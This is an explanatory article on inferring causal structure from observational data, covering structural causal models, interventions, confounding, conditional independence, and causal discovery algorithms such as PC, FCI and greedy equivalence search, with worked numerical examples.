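# Observational causal inference: recovering causal structure from data without experiments, and its uses in machine learning

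## What causal questions ask, and why experiments are often impossible

Observational causal inference is the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data that did not come from experiments, such as hospital files, household surveys, weather station readings or a shop's sales records. Causal questions are about the results of acting, such as whether a treatment prolongs the lives of cancer patients, whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, or which genes regulate which others. Randomised experiments are the usual way to answer these questions, and usually the better way when they are possible, but often they are not. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore worked out conditions under which observational data can be used instead. Machine learning researchers have more recently adopted these methods, hoping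 to build systems that keep working when circumstances change.

### Seeing and doing

Someone rolls two dice and records their sum, X, and the first minus the second, Y. Whenever the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is 0. If the record-keeper instead writes 2 for the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 one time in six, just as often as before the record was altered. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses this game to separate two quantities that are easily confused in ordinary language. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have if somebody set X to x, from outside, in every case.

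The two are easier to confuse with patients than with dice. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually brings high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks excellent. But 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

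The records are misleading because 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with 25% of the whole population. The 74% figure is right for predicting whether a treated patient will live, but a health official deciding whether to treat everyone needs the 25% figure.

### Structural causal models

A model that can answer both kinds of question needs more than a probability distribution. The standard choice is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, give one for a family of mice, with weights in grams:

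- G = 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin (somebody has modified both parents' genes for extra weight, or has not)
- F = 25 + 2G + noise (the father's weight)
- M = 20 + 2G + noise (the mother's weight)
- C = (F + M)/2 + noise (their child's weight)
- K = C + noise (the grandchild's weight)

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: G → F, G → M, F → C, M → C, C → K. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Running the equations many times, with fresh noise each time, gives samples from the observational distribution, the joint distribution of the variables when nobody intervenes.

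An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(C = 15) means replacing the equation for C with C = 15 and leaving the other equations alone, which removes the arrows into C from the graph. Grandchildren then average 15 grams instead of 23.5, and the parents' weights don't change. Observing a child that weighs 15 grams is different, because a light child is evidence of light parents. Interventions can also change a variable without fixing its value. Squires and Uhler describe an edit to the child's genome that reduces its weight by ten grams, so that C still depends on the parents but has a lower average.

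A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them dependent even if neither affects the other. G is a confounder of F and M, so the two parents' weights have a correlation of 0.5 in this model although the animals are unrelated. Fattening the father would not change the mother's weight. An environment is a setting in which data are collected, such as a hospital, a year or a laboratory condition. Some of the equations may differ between environments. A second colony of mice on a richer diet would be a second environment.

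### Why two variables do not settle the direction

Suppose we have measured only two variables, X and Y. In model 1, X is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36. In model 2, Y is standard normal and X = 0.8Y + noise with the same distribution as in model 1.

In model 1, Y has mean 0, variance 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and covariance 0.8 with X. Because X and Y are jointly normal, their means, variances and covariance determine their joint distribution. Model 2 is model 1 with X and Y swapped, which leaves all of these numbers unchanged. The two models therefore have the same joint distribution, and no sample from it, however large, can distinguish them.

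Interventions still have different effects in the two models. In model 1, do(X = 2) leaves the equation for Y unchanged, so Y = 0.8 × 2 + noise, with a mean of 1.6. In model 2, do(X = 2) removes the only equation that connects the two variables, so Y keeps its own distribution, with a mean of 0. A confounder can also produce the same data. In model 3, an unmeasured standard normal variable Z causes both variables, with X = √0.8 Z + noise and Y = √0.8 Z + noise, where each noise term is normal with variance 0.2. The variances are again 1 and the covariance is 0.8.

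| | Mean of Y where X happens to be 2 | Mean of Y after do(X = 2) | Mean of X after do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Model 2: Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Model 3: Z causes both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call a causal direction, or the size of an effect, identifiable when the available distribution and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Here they leave at least three. This pair is unusually symmetrical because the relation is linear and the noise is normal. Curved relations or other kinds of noise can sometimes distinguish the possible answers, but only if we assume something about the form of the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, the observational distribution does not determine the answers to questions about interventions. ("Almost all" means that the exceptions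 take up no volume in the space of models.) The theorem covers the case where only the distribution is known. Partial knowledge of the model, such as its graph, can be enough to answer questions about interventions from observational data.

### What randomisation does

An experimenter breaks the tie by setting X. In a randomised trial, a coin flip or a random number generator determines who gets the treatment, and this random assignment replaces the equation for X in the model. The assignment doesn't depend on anyone's health, income or character, so no arrow runs from these to X. Everything else that affects Y then has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the groups grow. Within the trial, P(Y | X = x) therefore equals P(Y | do(X = x)). A trial of the hypothetical drug would find survival of about 25% with it and 40% without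 it, whatever the doctors' prescribing habits had been.

An experimenter doesn't need to know what the confounders are, and no method that uses only observational data has this advantage in general. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Assigning places by lottery removes the link between motivation and enrolment, even if nobody can measure motivation.

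### Why the experiment is often missing

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, write that the required experiments are often "too expensive, unethical, or technically impossible". There are well-documented cases of each.

Nobody may deliberately expose children to lead to study the harm it does. Scientists understand well how the metal damages the body, but *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) explains that the evidence on how much it lowers intelligence or changes behaviour in people is therefore observational. Poorer families tend to live in older houses, with lead in the paint and pipes, and nearer to former industrial sites. Poverty also affects health and schooling in other ways, so it confounds comparisons between children with more and less exposure. Even research meant to reduce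 exposure can go wrong. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore recruited 108 families with young children to live in houses with differing amounts of lead, to compare ways of removing it. In two homes the children's blood lead reached toxic levels and, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, nobody informed the families or advised them to move out, and a lawsuit followed.

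Some randomised trials in environmental health are ethical, and researchers may give up on them too early. Allen, Barn and Lanphear (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Environmental Health Research*, report that such trials make up less than 1% of the field's publications. They argue for more of them, including trials of measures that remove a hazard.

Cost stopped a trial that might have settled whether a change of diet prevents heart attacks. In the 1960s the American cardiologist Irvine Page and others ran a pilot study that put about 2,000 men on specially prepared foods for up to two years. Brown and Page wrote in *Highlights of the recent national diet-heart study* that the main question "has not yet been tested". According to *Time*'s *To Save the Heart*, Page next wanted to put at least 40,000 men on an engineered diet for ten years, at a cost of $100 million or more. The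 government never financed this larger trial.

Trials of ordinary size are too small to detect effects on rare outcomes. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year of use, the vaccine was found to cause intussusception in some infants, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the risk at one in every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, too rare for the trials before licensing to establish. The makers of the next two vaccines ran trials of more than 60,000 infants each, as *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* recounts. One of these trials, described by Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, enrolled about 70,000 infants at over 500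 sites in 11 countries and found no difference in intussusception between vaccine and placebo. Studies in several countries after licensing nevertheless found roughly 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. At that rate, the roughly 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial would have had about two extra cases at most.

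Experiments are also difficult when outcomes take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues cite Swedish research that links childhood lead exposure to criminal convictions up to the age of 35. A trial to test this link would have to run for three decades.

Experiments cannot measure the effects of past events. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, changed the source of its drinking water, and lead leached from the old pipes. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* examines how this affected the city's schoolchildren. Measuring the effect requires comparing the children's results with those they would have had if the water had stayed clean, which nobody can observe. Even if an ethics committee allowed an experiment on other children, it would measure the effect of a different event.

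Finally, some systems cannot be manipulated at all. NASA's Kepler space telescope watched 150,000 stars for four years, looking for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. Astronomers cannot remove a planet to see how the star would look without it. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, describes how he and his collaborators noticed that stars light years apart shared the same pattern of noise. The stars could not have affected one another, so the shared noise had to come from the telescope, which was a confounder. The team could then use the other stars to predict the telescope's contribution to each star's record.

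Even when a trial is possible, its participants may not resemble the people its results are meant to guide. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* reports that the men in Page's diet study were middle-aged men living at home and residents of the Faribault State Hospital, a public institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The study included no women. Participants may also fail to comply, since the coin flip decides only which diet a man is told to follow. If the men who stick to the diet are also more careful about their health in other ways, comparing them with those who did not stick to it brings back the confounding. Comparing the groups as the coin assigned them remains sound, but it measures the effect of being told to follow the diet.

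### Finding the graph and measuring an effect

Inferring causes without an experiment involves two tasks. The first, usually called causal discovery or causal structure learning, is to find the causal graph. The second is to estimate the size of an effect, taking a graph as given. People who work on one task often assume that somebody else has finished the other.

Which task is harder depends on the subject. Mooij and colleagues point out that in epidemiology and economics the causal direction is often obvious in advance. The difficulty there is telling a real effect from confounding, as in the long dispute over smoking and lung cancer. But nobody can write down the graph for a cell with thousands of genes from general knowledge, and Squires and Uhler give gene regulation as the main reason for learning graphs from data. A mistake in the graph carries over to the estimated effect. Someone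 who believed model 1 when model 2 was true would estimate an effect of 1.6 with great precision, although the true effect was 0.

### From dependence to mechanisms

Both tasks need a rule for inferring causes from statistics. The Kepler team used the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. If X and Y are statistically dependent, then some variable Z causally influences both, and X and Y are independent when Z is held fixed. Z can be X or Y itself, when one causes the other. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) gives the version for events. A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so P(A, B) > P(A) · P(B). Given their common cause C, however, they are independent, so P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C), and the same equality holds when C is absent.

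In a standard example, countries with more breeding pairs of storks have more human births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor might drive both. Schölkopf suggests economic development as the third factor, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area. The principle guarantees an explanation of one of these kinds but does not identify which. It also needs a proviso, because selecting data on a common effect of two variables can make them dependent without a common cause. For example, a flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated faults, but a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start will find them strongly dependent, because a car in that garage with a good battery very probably has a bad starter.

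With more than two variables the causal graph gives more than a list of possible explanations. It splits the joint distribution into a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the mice this is

P(G, F, M, C, K) = P(G) · P(F | G) · P(M | G) · P(C | F, M) · P(K | C).

The rules of probability allow many other equally correct products, such as one that starts with the grandchild and works backwards. Only the causal product has a factor for each equation of the model. Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. An intervention such as do(C = 15) removes the factor P(C | F, M) and keeps the other four. The causal product also implies that certain variables are independent given others, and discovery methods use this to narrow down the graph.

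Schölkopf adds an assumption about how the factors relate to one another, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process that generates the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". His example is the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations. Raising a station would lower its temperature, but warming the air around it would not change its altitude, so A causes T. The distribution of station altitudes, P(A), differs between Austria and Switzerland. P(T | A) should stay much the same, because the physics by which height makes air colder is the same in both countries. If the distribution were instead split in the non-causal direction, into P(T) and P(A | T), both parts would differ between the countries.

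Model 1 gives a numerical example of this. Suppose a second environment raises the variance of X from 1 to 4 but leaves the mechanism that produces Y unchanged. The slope for predicting Y from X is still 0.8, but the variance of Y rises from 1 to 2.92, and the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to about 1.1. Only one mechanism changed, but someone who assumed that Y causes X would have to explain two changes. Comparing environments can therefore provide information about causal direction that a single dataset lacks.

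The principle combines two claims, which *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues should be kept separate. The first is that an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The do-notation would be of little use without this claim, but it can fail. Wang and colleagues note that giving a treatment may change how a patient behaves or reports symptoms, which also changes the equation for the outcome. The second claim is that knowing one mechanism doesn't help in learning another. *Causality in the human niche* questions this claim because similar objects tend to share causal properties, so learning how one works makes it easier to learn how the others do. The objection seems right for most of everyday life, but it matters less for the altitude example, which needs only the first claim.

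### Origins, and why machine learning took an interest

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first path diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, around 1920. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman, in 1923, and Donald Rubin, in 1974, described an effect as the difference between two potential outcomes for the same person, one with the treatment and one without, only one of which can be observed. In economics, Trygve Haavelmo had the idea in 1943 that an intervention replaces an equation, which Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called "wiping out" in 1960. In the 1980s and 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines connected such equations to graphs and to the independences that graphs imply. Pearl says the connection became clear to him from a slide in a 1991 lecture by Spirtes in Uppsala, which showed how a diagram changes when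 somebody manipulates a variable. Wang and colleagues treat these approaches, which once looked like rivals, as complementary and in many cases translatable into one another.

For a long time machine learning had little use for causal inference. Its methods mostly assume that a system will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data, and under that assumption correlations are as useful as causes for prediction. Schölkopf argues that many of the field's successes depended on this assumption, and that engineers sometimes arranged for it to hold. When it doesn't hold, he notes, an image classifier may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because its training pictures seldom showed cows there. Many researchers were drawn to causal inference by the hope that systems relying on stable mechanisms would be less prone to such failures.

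Acting on a prediction can cause trouble even when the world stays the same. Suppose a shopper looks for a laptop rucksack, and the web shop recommends a laptop to go with it. Laptops and laptop rucksacks sell together, and each predicts the other equally well, but people buy the rucksack because they already own the laptop. The recommendation is an intervention, and the sales records show only what shoppers did without one. More records of the same kind may not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, while the information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. These models are designed to make the gap as wide as possible, and it will be smaller in most real systems.

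## What conditional independence reveals about causal direction

Data on two correlated variables cannot by themselves establish the causal direction. Measuring more variables sometimes can, because different causal graphs can imply different independences among three or more variables. Researchers can test for these independences in observational data and rule out some graphs without an experiment.

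### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose two arrows link three variables, with B in the middle. In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C only through B. For example, in a family of mice, the father's weight might affect the grandchild's only through the child's. Heavy fathers would then have heavier grandchildren on average, but once we know the child's weight, also knowing the father's would not help predict the grandchild's.

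In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a confounder. The genetic modification is an example, with the parents' weights as A and C. The weights are correlated across all families, but the correlation disappears within the modified families and within the unmodified ones.

In a collider, A → B ← C, both arrows point into B, and the pattern is reversed. A and C are independent, but they become dependent when B is held fixed. The flat battery and the broken starter motor became dependent in this way when the mechanic saw only cars that would not start. Similarly, the parents' weights are independent among the modified mouse families, but they have a correlation of −0.2 among the modified families whose child weighs exactly 24 grams. If the father in such a family is unusually heavy, the mother is probably light, because otherwise the child would probably weigh more.

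| Graph | A and C | A and C with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B ← C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

### Reading independences from a graph

In a larger graph several paths may link two variables. A path is any route along the arrows, including routes that run against an arrow's direction. Suppose somebody holds fixed a set S of other variables. The set S blocks a path if

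- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or through others) is in S.

A set of variables S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Squires and Uhler apply this rule to two parent mice, F and M, which are connected by two paths, the fork F ← G → M and the collider F → C ← M. With nothing held fixed, the fork is open, so the parents are dependent. Holding G fixed blocks the fork, and the collider already blocks the other path, so the parents are d-separated. Holding the grandchild's weight K fixed as well makes them dependent again, because K is a descendant of C and carries information about it.

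Inferring a graph from data requires assumptions that connect d-separation with independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists four.

The causal Markov condition says that once a variable's direct causes are held fixed, the variable is independent of all the others except those it affects, directly or indirectly. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the data. Any structural causal model with independent noise terms satisfies this condition.

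Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It means that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. Without it, the Markov condition would rule out very little, since a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and so is compatible with any data. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an example where faithfulness fails. Opening a window cools a room, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the heating exactly offsets the cold air, the window and the temperature are independent, even though the window affects the temperature both directly and through the heating.

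Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. The fourth assumption is that the statistical tests give correct results.

### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

The first three rows of the table above are identical because the chain, the fork and the reversed chain can all produce the same distributions. The chain A → B → C gives the joint distribution P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | B). Since P(A) · P(B | A) and P(B) · P(A | B) both equal P(A, B), this distribution can also be written as P(B) · P(A | B) · P(C | B), the product for the fork. Rewriting P(B) · P(C | B) as P(C) · P(B | C) then gives the reversed chain. The collider's product, P(A) · P(C) · P(B | A, C), makes A and C independent and generally cannot be rewritten as any of the other three.

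Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. If an arrow does connect the causes, they are dependent no matter which variables are held fixed, so no independence between them can reveal the collider.

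A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, summarises a class. It has an arrow where every member of the class has that arrow, and an undirected edge where the direction varies between members. For the mice, the arrows in F → C ← M stay because they form a v-structure, and C → K stays because K → C would create new v-structures at C. The edges G – F and G – M become undirected, because a chain F → G → M or M → G → F would fit the data as well as the true fork. A researcher with only records of weights and genotypes could therefore learn that the child's weight affects the grandchild's, but would need common sense to know that the modification affects the parents.

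The number of graphs in an equivalence class varies widely. A path of 50 variables without colliders has 50 equivalent versions, one for each possible starting variable. When every pair of variables has an arrow between them, each ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph, so even three variables allow six graphs.

### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first initials, in 1991. It infers a CPDAG from independence tests. If the true graph is A → C ← B with C → D, and the tests make no errors, the algorithm recovers the direction of all three edges.

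1. PC starts with an undirected edge between every pair, which makes six: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
2. It tests each pair with nothing held fixed. A and B are independent, so it deletes A–B and records the empty set as the set that separated them. The other five pairs are dependent.
3. It tests the remaining pairs with one variable held fixed. Holding C fixed makes A and D independent, and B and D too. PC deletes A–D and B–D and records {C} as the separating set for each. No set separates the three pairs that remain, A–C, B–C and C–D.
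4. It looks at each pair of unconnected variables that share a neighbour. A and B share C. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, only a set containing C could have separated them. The empty set did, so C is a collider and PC draws A → C ← B.
5. It fills in arrows that the earlier ones force. If the last edge were D → C, then A → C ← D would be another collider, but the set that separated A from D contains C. The arrow must be C → D.

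The answer is complete in this case because the class contains only one graph. PC needs far fewer tests than a brute-force search. Zanga, Ozkirimli and Stella (2023) point out in *A Survey on Causal Discovery* that, in the worst case, a method must try every subset of the other variables for each pair. With 30 variables, that is 2²⁸ subsets per pair, or about 268 million. PC starts with small sets and draws them only from variables that are still neighbours of the pair.

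### When effects cancel

Now suppose three variables follow these equations, where the noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent and normal with variance 1:

- X1 = N1
- X2 = X1 + N2
- X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3

The true graph has three arrows, X1 → X2, X1 → X3 and X2 → X3. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives X3 = N1 − N2 + N3. Since X2 = N1 + N2, the covariance of X2 and X3 is 1 − 1 = 0. The common cause X1 contributes +2 to the covariance, and the direct effect of X2 on X3 contributes −2. Because the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means that X2 and X3 are independent.

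PC tests X2 and X3 with nothing held fixed, finds them independent, and deletes a true edge. X1 is correlated with each of the others, whether or not the remaining variable is held fixed, so PC keeps both of its edges. X1 is not in the (empty) separating set, so PC labels X1 a collider and returns X2 → X1 ← X3. This graph is missing one arrow and reverses the other two. A researcher who trusted it would expect an intervention on X1 to have no effect on X2 or X3, but raising X1 by one unit raises each of them by one unit on average.

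More data would not help, because exactly the same distribution would arise if X2 and X3 were independent causes of X1, with X1 = X2/2 + X3/3 + noise of variance 1/6. The error is also worse than leaving the causal directions undetermined, as PC would correctly do if the coefficient were 3 instead of 2. Nothing would cancel then, and PC would return three undirected edges.

### How tests work and how errors spread

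A conditional independence test starts from the hypothesis that X and Y are independent given S, and rejects it if the data would be surprising under it. The PC algorithm deletes the edge between X and Y whenever a test fails to reject, so it treats a lack of evidence for dependence as independence.

For continuous variables with linear relations, the usual test computes a partial correlation by regressing X on S and Y on S, then correlating the residuals. With n cases and k variables in S, the standard error is roughly 1/√(n − k − 3). With 1,000 cases and an empty S, this is about 0.03. At the 1% significance level, the test then detects a correlation only if the estimate is above about 0.08 in absolute value, so it misses a true correlation of 0.08 about half the time.

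Conditional independence is harder to test in other kinds of data. For yes-or-no variables, a test can compare X and Y within each combination of values of S. If S contains ten such variables, there are 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 patients average fewer than one per combination. Averin and colleagues describe six families of tests, including ones based on kernels, nearest neighbours and machine learning, that can detect curved relations. These tests still need some limit on how irregular the relations may be. Boeken and colleagues note that when the variable held fixed is continuous, every distribution has conditionally independent distributions arbitrarily close to it, in the sense of convergence in distribution. But a test that works in large samples exists if the densities are bounded and cannot change too abruptly.

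A single mistake can do more than add or delete one edge, because PC's later steps depend on its earlier results. Suppose that in the graph A → C ← B with C → D, the variables A, B and D each have a correlation of 0.25 with C. The correlation between A and D is then 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06, which a test at the 1% level with 1,000 cases misses about three times in four. When that happens, PC deletes A–D in the first round and records the empty set as the separating set, when it should have recorded C. The deletion is correct, but because C is not in the separating set, PC treats C as a collider and draws D → C. In about half of all samples of this size, PC makes this mistake with both A–D and B–D. The three arrows into C then fit every test result PC has recorded, and nothing in the output would alert a researcher that the arrow between C and D is reversed.

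In the opposite mistake, a chance correlation between A and B leaves an edge between them, which hides the collider at C. PC never restores a deleted edge, and a wrong deletion can also rule out a variable needed to separate another pair. Conservative PC, a variant, tests more sets before it declares a collider, and leaves the edges undirected when C is in some of the sets that separate A and B but not in others. This reduces the number of wrong arrows, but also the total number of arrows.

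### How common near-cancellations are

Exact cancellation requires a coincidence. In 1993 Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that in linear models with normal noise, coefficients drawn at random produce a faithful distribution with probability one. Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved the same for discrete variables. Boeken and colleagues have extended the idea to causal graphs without restricting the form of the distributions. They show that the faithful models are open and dense, meaning that every unfaithful model has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful model is surrounded by a region of only faithful ones.

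The region may be tiny, however, and a near-cancellation can produce the same test error as an exact one. If the coefficient 2 in the example above were 2.05, the distribution would be faithful, but the correlation between X2 and X3 would be only 0.02. PC would need about 16,000 cases to detect it half the time. PC becomes reliable for each faithful model at some sample size, but no single size is enough for all of them. James Robins and others proved in 2003 that, under faithfulness alone, no method has a sample size that is enough for every model.

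A guarantee of that kind requires a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness, under which the partial correlation between two variables must exceed a threshold λ in absolute value whenever the graph implies that they are dependent given some set of other variables. For PC, λ can shrink at a rate of about 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so λ = 0.01 corresponds very roughly to 10,000 cases.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, asked how often the stronger assumption holds. They generated random linear models with normal noise, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and computed every partial correlation. With 10 variables and about two neighbours each, nearly all models violated the assumption at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. They also proved lower bounds for particular shapes of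 graph. For 10 variables their formulas give these minimum shares of models that violate the assumption:

| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree, with arrows leading away from one root | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| A ring (whose arrows still form no loop) | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One cause, eight intermediate variables, one common effect | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

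A tree has only one path between any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and the violations come from arrows whose effects are close to zero. Missing those arrows may not matter much. When Uhler and colleagues kept all coefficients away from zero, violations in trees fell sharply. The change made hardly any difference in the third shape, which has eight routes between cause and effect, because strong effects cancel there as easily as weak ones.

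Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages depend on how the coefficients are drawn. Coefficients concentrated near zero would produce more violations, and coefficients near −1 and 1 would produce fewer. The criterion is also strict. Ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations, and one small value among those that should be large counts as a violation, although it might make PC miss only one edge or none. When Uhler and colleagues checked only the conditions PC needs to find the right edges, the share of violations was slightly lower.

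The difficulty remains when relations are nonlinear. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) generated nonlinear data from small random neural networks and used rank correlations in place of ordinary ones. With six variables and about one neighbour each, about half of the models satisfied the assumption at λ = 0.03, and 20% did at λ = 0.1. They then tried to recover graphs of five variables by fitting networks to every possible set of causes and scoring every possible graph, so that neither a poor search nor a poorly chosen network could explain a failure. Models with a λ of about 0.2 needed as few as 20 cases, while all those that needed 8,000 had a λ below 0.05. The method recovered the correct graph for 34 of 90 datasets with 2,500 cases, and for 35 with 8,000.

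Some systems exist to produce cancellations, including thermostats and the many processes that keep body temperature or blood sugar steady. Drawing coefficients uniformly probably understates the problem in these systems.

Faithfulness can fail without any cancelling paths. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, so PC deletes every edge in its first round. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that can recover such links, where variables are informative only together. The method produced extra edges, wrongly excluded others, and sometimes failed to finish.

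### Allowing for hidden confounders

PC can go wrong even with perfect independence tests if a common cause is unmeasured. Suppose a town records ice-cream promotions, ice-cream sales, the price of sun cream and cases of sunburn, but not sunshine, which makes sales and sunburn rise together. Promotions raise sales but are unrelated to sunburn, and the price of sun cream affects sunburn but not ice-cream sales. PC's collider rule gives an arrow from sunburn to sales when applied to promotions, sales and sunburn, but an arrow from sales to sunburn when applied to the price of sun cream, sunburn and sales. No graph over the four measured variables fits all the test results.

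Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, extends PC to such cases. It drops the assumption of causal sufficiency and returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of each edge carries a mark of its own. An arrowhead at Y on the edge between X and Y means that Y does not cause X. A tail at X means that X does cause Y, perhaps through other variables, and a circle means that the independences leave the matter open. Zanga and colleagues explain the combinations:

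- X → Y: X causes Y. A hidden confounder may also affect both.
- X ↔ Y: neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause.
- X ○→ Y: Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y, or a hidden confounder affects both, or both are true.
- X ○–○ Y: the data do not rule out either direction or a hidden confounder.

For the town, FCI correctly returns sales ↔ sunburn without any measurement of sunshine. With only two variables, it could return nothing more specific than ○–○.

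On the four-variable example, A → C ← B with C → D, FCI gives A ○→ C ←○ B and C → D. A hidden variable, rather than A itself, may account for the link between A and C. But FCI still concludes that C causes D, and the data also rule out a hidden confounder of the two. If a hidden variable L affected both, C would be a collider on the path A → C ← L → D, so A and D would be dependent given C, and they are not. Under faithfulness, observational data on four variables can therefore be enough to establish that one causes another. However, this conclusion relies on a test finding no dependence, and with a small sample the test can miss dependence that exists. Zanga and colleagues note that methods of this type often perform poorly on small samples.

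### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods give every candidate graph a mark for how well it explains all the data, and look for the best one. Most use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L),

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of cases, and L the likelihood, meaning the probability (or probability density) of the data under the graph with its best-fitting parameters. Lower is better. An extra arrow always improves the fit a little, and the first term charges for it.

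For linear models with normal noise, the BIC score is a sum with one term for each variable. Apart from constants, each term is n times the logarithm of the variance that the variable's direct causes leave unexplained, plus ln(n) for each of those causes. With n = 1,000 cases, an extra arrow improves the score only if the partial correlation exceeds about 0.08, so a BIC search misses dependences about as weak as those a test at the 1% level misses. Its advantage is that it scores all the arrows together, so it can correct a misjudged arrow.

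Scoring cannot distinguish equivalent graphs. For two variables, the score of X → Y depends on Var(X) × Var(Y given X), and the score of Y → X depends on Var(Y) × Var(X given Y). Both products equal the determinant of the covariance matrix, so the scores are equal. Scoring also fails in the cancelling example. The wrong graph, X2 → X1 ← X3, has one fewer arrow than the true graph but can produce the same distribution, so it gets a better BIC score, and its advantage grows with the sample size.

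There are 543 directed acyclic graphs on four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, so finding the one with the best score is a large search. Exact methods avoid listing every graph but still become impractical beyond roughly 30 variables. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which David Chickering analysed in 2002, moves between equivalence classes. It starts with an empty graph, repeatedly adds the edge that most improves the score until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. Under faithfulness and causal sufficiency, GES finds the right class in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, it can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

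*Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) introduces FLOP (Fast Learning of Order and Parents), an algorithm that takes longer steps than GES by searching over orderings of the variables. In a given ordering, a variable's causes can only come before it, so there can be no loops, and FLOP only has to choose each variable's causes from the earlier variables. It adds any that improve the score, then drops any that have become unnecessary. To improve the ordering, it tries one variable at a time in every other position and keeps the best, which can change many arrows at once.

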